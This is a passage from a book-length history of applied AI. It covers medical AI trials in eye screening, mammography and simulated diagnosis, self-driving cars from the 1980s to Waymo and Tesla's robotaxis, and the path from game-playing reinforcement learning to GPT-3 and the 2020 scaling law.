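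Google then tried the system in eleven Thai clinics, where Emma Beede and her colleagues watched nurses use it in 2018 and 2019. The clinics had been sending their photographs to eye doctors and waiting weeks for an answer, which the program was supposed to give within minutes. But it rejected about 21% of the first 1,838 photographs because they were not clear enough to grade. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly, so their photographs were often worse than those used in the laboratory. Slow internet also delayed uploads, and one nurse reported screening only ten patients in two hours.

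Rejections were a much bigger problem here than they had been with LeCun's check reader. In the Thai clinics, a patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong in it. The specialist was often at another hospital, and the trip could mean missing a day's work. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part for this reason. The network might have been as accurate as ever on clear photographs, but a clinic could not learn from the laboratory figures how many of its own photographs would be clear.

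### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose students had built AlexNet, told an audience in Toronto in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now". He expected neural networks to read scans better than radiologists within five years, but said it might take ten. An American doctor trains in radiology for about five years after medical school, so on his main forecast anyone who started in 2016 would have qualified at about the time neural networks became better at reading scans.

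*Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that radiologists are still in demand a decade after Hinton's remark. Most of the article is about the technologists who operate the scanners. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 of them, roughly 600 fewer than a labour market of its size would normally have. Jones runs workforce programmes at a hospital system that trains technologists, so he has a reason to stress the shortage. The shortage is no evidence either way about how well computers read scans, because a program that reads scans does not position patients in the scanner.

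Demand for radiologists has risen 26% since the forecast, according to Dans (2026) in *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists*. Radiology staffs at some employers have grown faster. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016.

Part of the explanation is that radiologists do more than read images. They also advise other doctors, decide which scan a patient needs and carry out procedures such as biopsies. A 2013 study of radiologists in Vancouver found that they spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. If that is typical, radiologists would still have nearly two-thirds of their current work to do even if a program read every image perfectly.

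Most radiologists now work with AI to some degree, but estimates of how many vary widely. Dans says nearly all of them use it every day. In a 2024 survey of members of the European Society of Radiology, 48% of respondents were using it, up from 20% in 2018. The difference may be due partly to two years of growth and partly to the definition of "using AI", which can mean anything from detecting tumours to tidying up a dictated report.

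Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, an article on the conservative site Townhall, reports more bluntly that Hinton admits his predictions about jobs were wrong. Hinton's clarification is reasonable for image analysis, but his 2016 advice was about how many radiologists to train, and hospitals that had followed it would now be short of them.

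### Trials in breast screening

Breast screening suits AI unusually well. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and most of the images show nothing wrong. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, which covers Germany's programme, reports that radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week and that screening programmes are short of radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German figures from 2011 to 2016, when screening found only about 70–72% of cancers even with two readers.

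The best evidence comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. The software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also see the software's findings.

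If 100 of every 1,000 examinations score 10, radiologists do 900 single readings and 200 for the double-read group, or 1,100 instead of the 2,000 needed to read every examination twice. That is a 45% reduction, close to the 44% measured in the trial.

An early analysis of the trial covered the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of clinical AI, reports that radiologists using AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for radiologists working without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so at that point the trial showed only that AI had not made screening worse. Radiologists mistakenly called back 1.5% of healthy women in both groups.

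The results became stronger once the researchers analysed all of the roughly 106,000 participants. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives detection rates of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, an increase of 29%. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The panel thinks the increase was mostly a real gain, since many of the extra cancers were small but invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

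A better test is the number of interval cancers, which appear between screenings and have often been missed at the earlier one. The AI group had 12% fewer. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI was no worse on this measure, and it did. It will take many more years to establish whether the extra detection saves lives. Even so, this is far better evidence than MYCIN or the eye-screening network had when their makers first reported success, because it comes from ordinary patients in a working screening programme.

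### Diagnosing simulated patients

Mammography software is limited to one question about one kind of image, while language models can work through a whole case. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that does this.

In a 2025 paper, Nori and colleagues turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before settling on one diagnosis. A separate language model has the full case file and reveals only what is asked for. If someone orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the model invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. Physicians checked 508 of these replies, questioned eight, and found that none gave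 away the diagnosis.

MAI-DxO has a single language model play five doctors. One ranks the likely diseases, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to wasteful tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, used alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

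Across all the 2025 cases, o3 alone was right 78.6% of the time at an average cost of $7,850. One version of the panel reached 79.9% for about $2,400. Most of the diagnostic skill therefore came from the language model, and the panel mainly saved money.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the newer results. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these figures:

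| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials | Physicians without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard journal cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | not given |

(The report on the emergency cases does not state what the physicians could look up, so their 47% may not belong strictly in that column.)

The physicians were generalists, and the journal's cases come from every branch of medicine. In a hospital, the physicians would have referred many of these patients to a specialist. The study did not test specialist teams. It shows that the system beats a generalist working alone, which is still a remarkable result and would matter most where specialists are scarce.

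Simulated cases also leave out much of what makes diagnosis difficult. A real patient may forget when the pain began, or lie about drinking. Somebody has to examine the patient and notice what is worth reporting, and test results can take days. None of the journal cases in the 2025 version involved a healthy person, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose disease in healthy people. A program that always checked for rare diseases could do well on these cases but order unnecessary biopsies for people with colds. Simulations also can't show whether patients get better.

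Another 2026 study was closer to clinical practice because it used records from a real emergency department. An OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). At each stage of care, the model had only the information available at that point. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told NPR that it "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department", TechSpot reported. But the model relied on notes from hospital staff who had already questioned and examined the patients.

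Microsoft plans to have patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston talk to MAI-DxO directly, while physicians assess the same patients independently. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* reports that this work will test how well the tool can sort patients by urgency in emergency waiting rooms. Microsoft has not given a start date.

### Law and payment

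Eye screening in the United States is a rare case in which the legal and payment questions were settled but use remained low. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy without a doctor interpreting the photograph. Since 2021 clinics have had a standard billing code for this kind of test. Yet a study of American insurance claims up to June 2023 found only about 15,000 claims for the test, in a country where more than 30 million people have diabetes. Clinics still had to buy a camera, train someone to use it and find time for the test during a visit.

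Payment is more of an obstacle in ordinary American radiology. Insurers mostly pay for a doctor's interpretation of a scan, and a doctor has to sign the report. A hospital that buys reading software therefore pays for both the software and the doctor, and gets its money back only if the radiologists work faster or the scans bring in extra patients. A Swedish screening programme that pays two readers for each mammogram can save one fee by replacing a reader with software.

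In breast screening, the legal requirement that a doctor be involved also has a technical justification. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that the newer software gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had caught at screening. If a programme had let the software clear everything below that score by itself, it would have missed about one in fifteen of those cancers. The older version, used in MASAI, would have missed about one in eight.

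## Self-driving cars

Computers steered vans along German motorways in the 1980s, but the public could not hail a driverless car until 2020. A driverless taxi has to be extremely reliable before it is of any use, because nobody on board checks its decisions. In breast screening, by contrast, a radiologist can check the software's findings before anyone acts on them.

### Demonstrations from 1985 to 2010

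DARPA dropped the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a Strategic Computing project, at the end of 1987. The contractor Martin Marietta built the vehicle, a large eight-wheeled truck, near Denver. In May 1985 it followed about a kilometre of road at walking pace, and by 1987 it could reach about 20 km/h. *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, describes how the program could tell asphalt from the dirt beside it, but mud on the asphalt, shadows and the low autumn sun confused it. The truck could succeed on a stretch of road one day and fail there the next.

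Ernst Dickmanns of the Bundeswehr University in Munich got much further with less computing. In 1987 his five-tonne Mercedes van reached 96 km/h on an empty stretch of autobahn. Its processors were too slow to analyse whole pictures, so the program kept a running estimate of the road's curve and the van's position. It used this estimate to predict where the lane edges would appear in the next picture, searched only there, and then corrected the estimate by the gap between the predicted and actual positions. In 1995 a Mercedes saloon with a later version of the system drove from Munich to Denmark and back at up to 175 km/h, and the computer was in control for about 95% of the distance. The car once went 158 km without help, but on average somebody had to take over every 9 km.

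That same summer, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University rode in a minivan from Pittsburgh to San Diego. A computer steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%, while the two men worked the accelerator and brake. Their program converted the camera image into a view from above and tested several possible curves for the road, shifting the rows of the image sideways to undo each one. With the right curve, the lane markings, tyre tracks and oil stains lined up as straight stripes. The program needed no particular kind of road marking, but it could not stop for obstacles. Because a person still had to steer for about 2% of the trip, a taxi using the program would have needed a driver on board the whole way.

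DARPA returned to the problem in 2004 with a $1 million race across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started, and the one that went farthest, from Carnegie Mellon, got stuck after about seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a similar course of 132 miles, and Stanford's entry won in just under seven hours. The course had no traffic, and DARPA had given each team a file of nearly 3,000 map points to follow. The third race, in November 2007, took place on the streets of a closed air force base, which the vehicles shared with each other and with cars driven by professionals. Six of the eleven vehicles finished the course, which had no pedestrians.

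In 2009 Google hired several people who had worked on the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon vehicles, including Sebastian Thrun. Their first goal was for a car to drive ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without a person touching the controls. They could retry a route until the car completed it, and they had finished all ten by the end of 2010.

### Forecasts from 2012 to 2020

The DARPA vehicles had gone from seven miles to 132 in nineteen months, and Google's cars were soon driving journalists around. Many people in the industry concluded that only a few years of work remained:

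| Date | Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years | The public got a driverless service in October 2020, in part of Phoenix |
| August 2013 | Nissan | Affordable self-driving cars on sale by 2020 | Nissan sold only driver assistance |
| August 2016 | Ford | Cars with no steering wheel or pedals in a ride service by 2021 | Ford gave up on its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022 |
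| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
| October 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip |
| November 2017 | General Motors | A large robotaxi service in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022 |
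| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla's first robotaxi rides came in June 2025 |
| July 2020 | Elon Musk, Tesla | The basics of a car that can drive anywhere, complete that year | No such car existed in mid-2026 |

Brin came closest, but Waymo, the Alphabet company that grew out of Google's project, also overestimated how fast it would grow. In March 2018 it announced it would take up to 20,000 Jaguars in the first two years of production, enough for a million rides a day. Bloomberg's city-by-city estimates, cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026), add up to at least 3,600 Waymo cars in September 2026. Most of these companies were raising money or selling cars when they made their forecasts, which gave them a reason to pick early dates.

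Sceptics made mistakes too. In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let people choose their own pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Anyone in San Francisco could use such a service by 2024. Brooks has since acknowledged that it arrived eight years earlier than he had predicted, but he points out that people still help the cars remotely.

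### Why a perfect ride proves little

If a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles on average, it will complete 99.8% of 20-mile test rides without making one, and a journalist who goes along for a ride will probably be impressed. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities where it operates are in a crash that injures someone about once every 256,000 miles. If each of the car's mistakes injured someone, it would be in such crashes about 25 times as often as human drivers.

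The mistakes that remain in a good system mostly come from unusual situations, such as a mattress on the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Each kind of situation is so rare that handling it correctly barely reduces the total number of mistakes, and engineers have to drive much further to find the next one.

Andrej Karpathy, who led the team behind Tesla's driving software from 2017 to 2022, calls the work of making a demonstration reliable the "march of nines". He told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and that each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about as much work as the first. He thought his team had got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla. He also recalled a faultless ride in one of Google's cars about a decade earlier, and gave the long wait since then as one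 reason to expect slow progress in AI generally.

If Karpathy is right, reliability improves exponentially. At one nine every two years, the distance between failures doubles about every seven months, but nobody can do without a driver until that distance is very long. The 1995 Mercedes went 9 km, or 5.6 miles, between interventions. To match the 256,000 miles that people drive between injury crashes, that distance would have to grow tenfold between four and five times. (This is only a rough comparison, because most of the interventions prevented nothing worse than a missed lane.)

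There is some evidence of steady improvement. California makes companies report how often a test driver has to take over. Waymo's average rose from 1,244 miles between takeovers in 2015 to 29,945 in 2020, doubling every thirteen months. In 2021 it fell to about 8,000, probably because Waymo was doing far more of its testing in San Francisco. So the figure depends heavily on where the cars drive, and companies have some freedom to decide which takeovers count.

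### How many miles would show that a car is safe

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked this out for deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Let R be the number of deaths per mile with human drivers, and suppose that a driverless fleet is exactly as dangerous. If deaths happen independently of each other, the chance that the fleet drives n miles without one is

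(1 − R)^n ≈ e^(−Rn)

A clean record is convincing only if such a fleet would have been unlikely to achieve it by luck. To be confident to a level C that the fleet is safer than human drivers, this chance must be no more than 1 − C. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

n = −ln(1 − C) / R

American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That distance is −ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by the death rate per mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover it.

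A single death during testing raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving if the rate matched that of human drivers. In principle, a major change to the software restarts the count. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test driving before releasing them to the public.

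Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can learn fairly early whether its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, but has to wait much longer to find out about deaths. Human drivers have one injury crash every 256,000 miles, so about 770,000 miles without one would be enough to show that a company's cars have a lower rate.

### Uber and Cruise

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. The engineers had also not designed it to account for people crossing away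 from a crosswalk. The safety driver behind the wheel had been watching a television programme on her phone. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

Cruise's accident involved an even less likely series of events. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The car braked but ran her over and stopped. Its software misidentified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over, so it dragged her about six metres towards the kerb. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

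Neither company had driven far enough to establish a meaningful fatality rate. But Uber's car failed in a common situation, since people cross roads in the wrong place every day. The Cruise crash is a better example of Karpathy's later nines, because few engineers would have thought to test what the car did with a person underneath it.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no driver, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*.

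That is almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation, but the formula applies only to a fleet that has been in no fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in one of the other vehicles. The Waymo was not at fault, but the national death rate includes such crashes. The evidence for Waymo's safety therefore comes mostly from data on injuries.

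Waymo's own analysis, published in September 2026, covers about 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. In a smaller independent study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined the crash reports that companies had to file with the US government from 2021 to 2024. They read the descriptions and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often.

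The two analyses agree fairly well about injuries, but they differ more between cities. The first two columns of figures are Waymo's, in injury crashes per million miles up to March 2026, and the last column is from the IIHS:

| City | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Waymo's police-reportable crashes compared with human drivers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.57 | 2.03 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 0.70 | 7.25 | 35% lower |
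| Los Angeles | 0.91 | 2.42 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.70 | 3.35 | 4% higher |

The IIHS data include too few driverless miles in Austin for that city's result to mean much. Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco depends on a very high estimate of the human crash rate. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which is reasonable because busy streets have more crashes. It also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the overall reduction at that date would have been about 73% instead of 82%.

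Waymo's cars almost certainly injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same streets. Waymo's record includes little driving in snow, because the cities it covers hardly get any, and the company's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. The IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company, since only Waymo had published its driverless mileage.

### Whether the rides grew exponentially

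Waymo's ridership grew exponentially, or very nearly, for two years. It rose from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, which is 4.6 doublings in 23 months, or one every five months. By the article's calculation, Waymo would probably reach a million rides a week by early 2026 at this rate.

Waymo reached half of that. It announced 500,000 paid rides a week in late March 2026, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, so the latest doubling had taken eleven months. In November a spokesperson still put the figure at "over half a million". Ridership could have grown a good deal by then and still fit that description. FutureSearch also reports that Waymo's weekly driverless miles rose by about half between the spring and late November, to 6 million.

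Waymo's cumulative mileage makes the slowdown harder to see, because a running total rises even when weekly mileage is flat. Waymo (2023) reported on its first million driverless miles. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives the total through September 2025, and Waymo puts it at 220.6 million by March 2026. The cars added 50.7 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, only slightly more than the average of about 47 million per quarter over the previous two quarters.

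California publishes the most detailed figures, which Hubbard (2026) analyses in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo gave a record 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. At that rate, rides double about every twenty months. But Waymo gave 3% fewer rides in the third quarter than in the second. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months, until the end of July, and Hubbard thinks this explains much of the weak summer.

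This slowdown could be the upper part of an S-curve or just a bad year. Waymo was still opening new markets, and Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, counts 15 American cities by the end of October. Expanding into new cities can restore the old growth rate for a while, but it does not show that demand in San Francisco will keep doubling.

### What still limits the service

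A shortage of cars does not seem to have held Waymo back in California that summer. Its fleet there drove 18% more miles in the third quarter than in the second but gave fewer rides. The share of miles driven without a passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Some of the empty cars were probably preparing for new areas, and others may have been waiting for customers.

The cars also still need human help. By Hubbard's count, Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times in California that quarter, about once every 200 miles. The staff respond to the car's requests for guidance but do not have to prevent crashes, so the cars can need this help and still have a very good safety record. But requests have grown in step with the miles driven, so Waymo needs more help as it expands. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could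 treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but many requested confirmation at the same time. They waited for responses in the middle of junctions, and Waymo had to suspend the service.

Money is another limit. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million, according to Hong. The division's revenue grew only 8% in a year. It has other businesses, so Waymo's own loss is unknown. Investors are still willing to pay for expansion. Waymo raised $16 billion from them in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October.

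Tesla is growing faster than Waymo, but from a much smaller base. It began its robotaxi service in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and human supervisors on board. In August 2026, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the supervisors seemed to have gone. Tesla's total unsupervised miles rose from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by 3 September, according to James (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. In one week in mid-October, its cars drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's had averaged per week there in the spring, and Musk declared that the race "was never a real contest". Lambert points out that Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week nationwide in the spring, seven times as many as Tesla drove in its best week.

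On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not say whether this includes supervised driving. It may well, because otherwise the fleet would have averaged about 690,000 miles a week since early September, more than in its best week up to late October. Kothari puts the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles, using a tracker that relies partly on volunteers. In China, Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, about as many as Waymo had given six months earlier.

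## Game-playing agents and language models before ChatGPT

Between 2013 and 2022, while self-driving companies were missing their deadlines, other AI laboratories built programs that learned to play Atari games from the screen, beat champions at Go and the video game Dota 2, and wrote news stories that readers had trouble telling from human ones. The game-playing programs led to almost no products, and relatively few people used the language models until OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

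### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it is in some situation s, takes an action a and receives a reward r, such as points in a game. Nobody tells it which action was right. One common method, Q-learning, estimates the value Q(s, a), which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The true values satisfy

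Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. After each move the agent shifts its estimate of the left side towards the right side. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a move earns nothing but leads to a situation worth 10. The move is then worth 9, and an earlier move that leads to it is worth 8.1. In this way credit for a reward spreads back to the moves that made it possible.

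In the early 1990s a neural network called TD-Gammon used a similar method to reach a superhuman level at backgammon. Researchers who tried the same approach on chess, Go and draughts had less success, and many concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force a program to explore. Twenty years later *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), from the London start-up DeepMind, combined Q-learning with a convolutional network. The network took in the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 pixels on a side, and gave a value for each joystick action. The same design learned seven games, beating all earlier learning methods on six of them and an expert human on three. Training took 10 million frames, which is about two days of play at normal speed, or about a week if that count leaves out the frames the agent skipped, which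 were most of them.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, but the Atari program had no use outside research. The method also did poorly on some games for years. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player must get a long series of moves right before scoring any points, so an agent that starts with random moves has almost nothing to learn from. *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success on a set of 57 Atari games to 2020.

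### Go, Dota 2 and a robot hand

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. A Go player has about 250 legal moves each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, which allows some 10^360 sequences. In symbolic AI, people had to supply the heuristics for such problems, but AlphaGo learned its own from records of human games and from games it played against itself. One neural network suggested promising moves and another estimated who was winning, so the program had to search only a tiny part of the possibilities.

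Professional Go players now study with programs of this kind. DeepMind's first system with major uses outside games was AlphaFold, which in 2020 predicted the shapes of many proteins accurately enough to help biologists. It learned from known protein structures rather than by playing games.

OpenAI's Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five, required much more training. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and neither can see the whole map. The program made about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game, choosing each time from at least 8,000 possible actions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that training took ten months and about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. Training lasted 25 times as long as AlphaGo's, and the network was 20 times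 larger.

On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, 2–0. The public then played 7,257 games against it over four days and won 42. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games that OpenAI counted as wins, but the program also won 99% of the games that people finished. OpenAI had simplified the game, however. Players normally choose from 117 characters with different powers, but OpenAI Five could handle only 17.

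OpenAI reused its Dota 2 training software to teach a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the hand had to turn them without dropping the cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained the hand's controller entirely in simulation. It practised for the equivalent of about 13,000 years, using 64 graphics chips and 920 computers. The simulator kept varying details such as friction and the size of the cube, so that the controller could handle the real hand as one more variation.

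The hand solved the hardest scrambles in two of ten attempts and easier ones in six, but it needed a cube with sensors inside. When it relied on cameras to follow the faces, it solved the easier scrambles in two of ten attempts and the hardest in none. The gap between simulation and reality could be large even in a simpler test, turning a block to a series of positions. A controller trained with hand-picked variations averaged 42.5 turns out of 50 in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. The team's best controller managed 32 on the real hand. OpenAI had closed its robotics team by 2021, although other groups still train robots, especially walking ones, in randomised simulations.

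All these systems could practise easily and got a clear score. A game program can lose a million times without harming anyone, and the rules determine who won. Most paid work has no simulator and no agreed score, so a better game player was not much closer to being useful in an office. The robot hand had a simulator, but it differed too much from reality.

### GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3

Language models could learn from text that people had already written. They predict what comes next, as the IBM group's word counts did, but OpenAI's models used a transformer, a neural network built around the attention mechanism. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's size is its number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts.

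| Model | Date | Parameters | Training text | Main use at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | about 117 million | 7,000 unpublished books | research |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages | research and online demonstrations |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web | paid service for software developers |

GPT-1 had to be adapted to each task. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues first trained it to predict text from books, then on labelled examples of a particular task, such as answering questions from school exams. It set new records on 9 of 12 tasks. Each new task still required collecting labelled examples, often thousands of them.

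GPT-2 could attempt tasks without this extra training. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that GPT-2 scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, against a previous best of 63.7% and more than 92% for people. In this test, named after SHRDLU's creator, a system must work out what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone does not settle it, just as grammar does not settle the meaning of "pen" in Bar-Hillel's example. On familiar subjects, GPT-2 wrote a reasonable passage about half the time. It also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water.

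OpenAI first withheld the full model because it feared people would use it for spam and fake news. It released larger and larger versions during the year and the full one that November, as ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) reported. Meanwhile, a programmer named Adam King put a smaller version on a website called Talk to Transformer, where visitors could type a sentence and see the model continue it.

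GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in a user's prompt, with no change to its weights. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that GPT-2 had mostly lacked this ability. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a benchmark in which models predict the last word of a passage. GPT-3 got 76% right with no examples and 86% with several, while the previous record was 68%. It could also add three-digit numbers and write short news articles that people struggled to recognise as machine-made.

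Training GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, nearly five times as much computing as OpenAI Five. (This figure uses the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, or 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens.) From June 2020 OpenAI sold access to developers, who could connect their own programs to the model. The products that came before ChatGPT served narrow groups. Start-ups used GPT-3 to write advertising copy, and GitHub based a programming assistant, Copilot, on a descendant of the model and opened it to all programmers in June 2022.

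### The 2020 scaling law

In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published a formula for how language models improve with size. They measured a model's loss, the average of −ln p over a text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. For models with enough training text, they found

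L(N) = (Nc/N)^a

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that store the vocabulary and word positions. The constant Nc is about 8.8 × 10^13 and a is about 0.076. Ten times more parameters multiply the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, which lowers it by 16%. The formula gives these values:

| Parameters | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.83 | 17 |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 10.8 |
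| 10 billion | 1.99 | 7.3 |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 5.3 |

Perplexity is the IBM group's measure of how many equally likely choices a model faces, here counted in tokens instead of words.

The law describes slow but extremely regular improvement. Doubling a model's size lowers its loss by only 5%, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times more parameters. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found no sign of the trend ending. They expected it to break down around a trillion parameters, though they thought this estimate could be ten times too high or too low. GPT-3 then extended the related trend between loss and computing power by another factor of a hundred, and Brown and colleagues saw at most a slight departure from it.

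### Steady progress or a curiosity

*Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), an interview given after ChatGPT had succeeded, describes the split in opinion over GPT-2. Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, recalls that his team gave GPT-2 five English sentences with French translations, then a sixth in English, and it answered in French. The translation was terrible, almost worse than replacing each word using a dictionary. His group saw "the beginning of something amazing", while others saw a bot that translated badly. OpenAI had tried to keep other languages out of GPT-2's training text and left only about 10 megabytes of French, so the result was more impressive than it looked.

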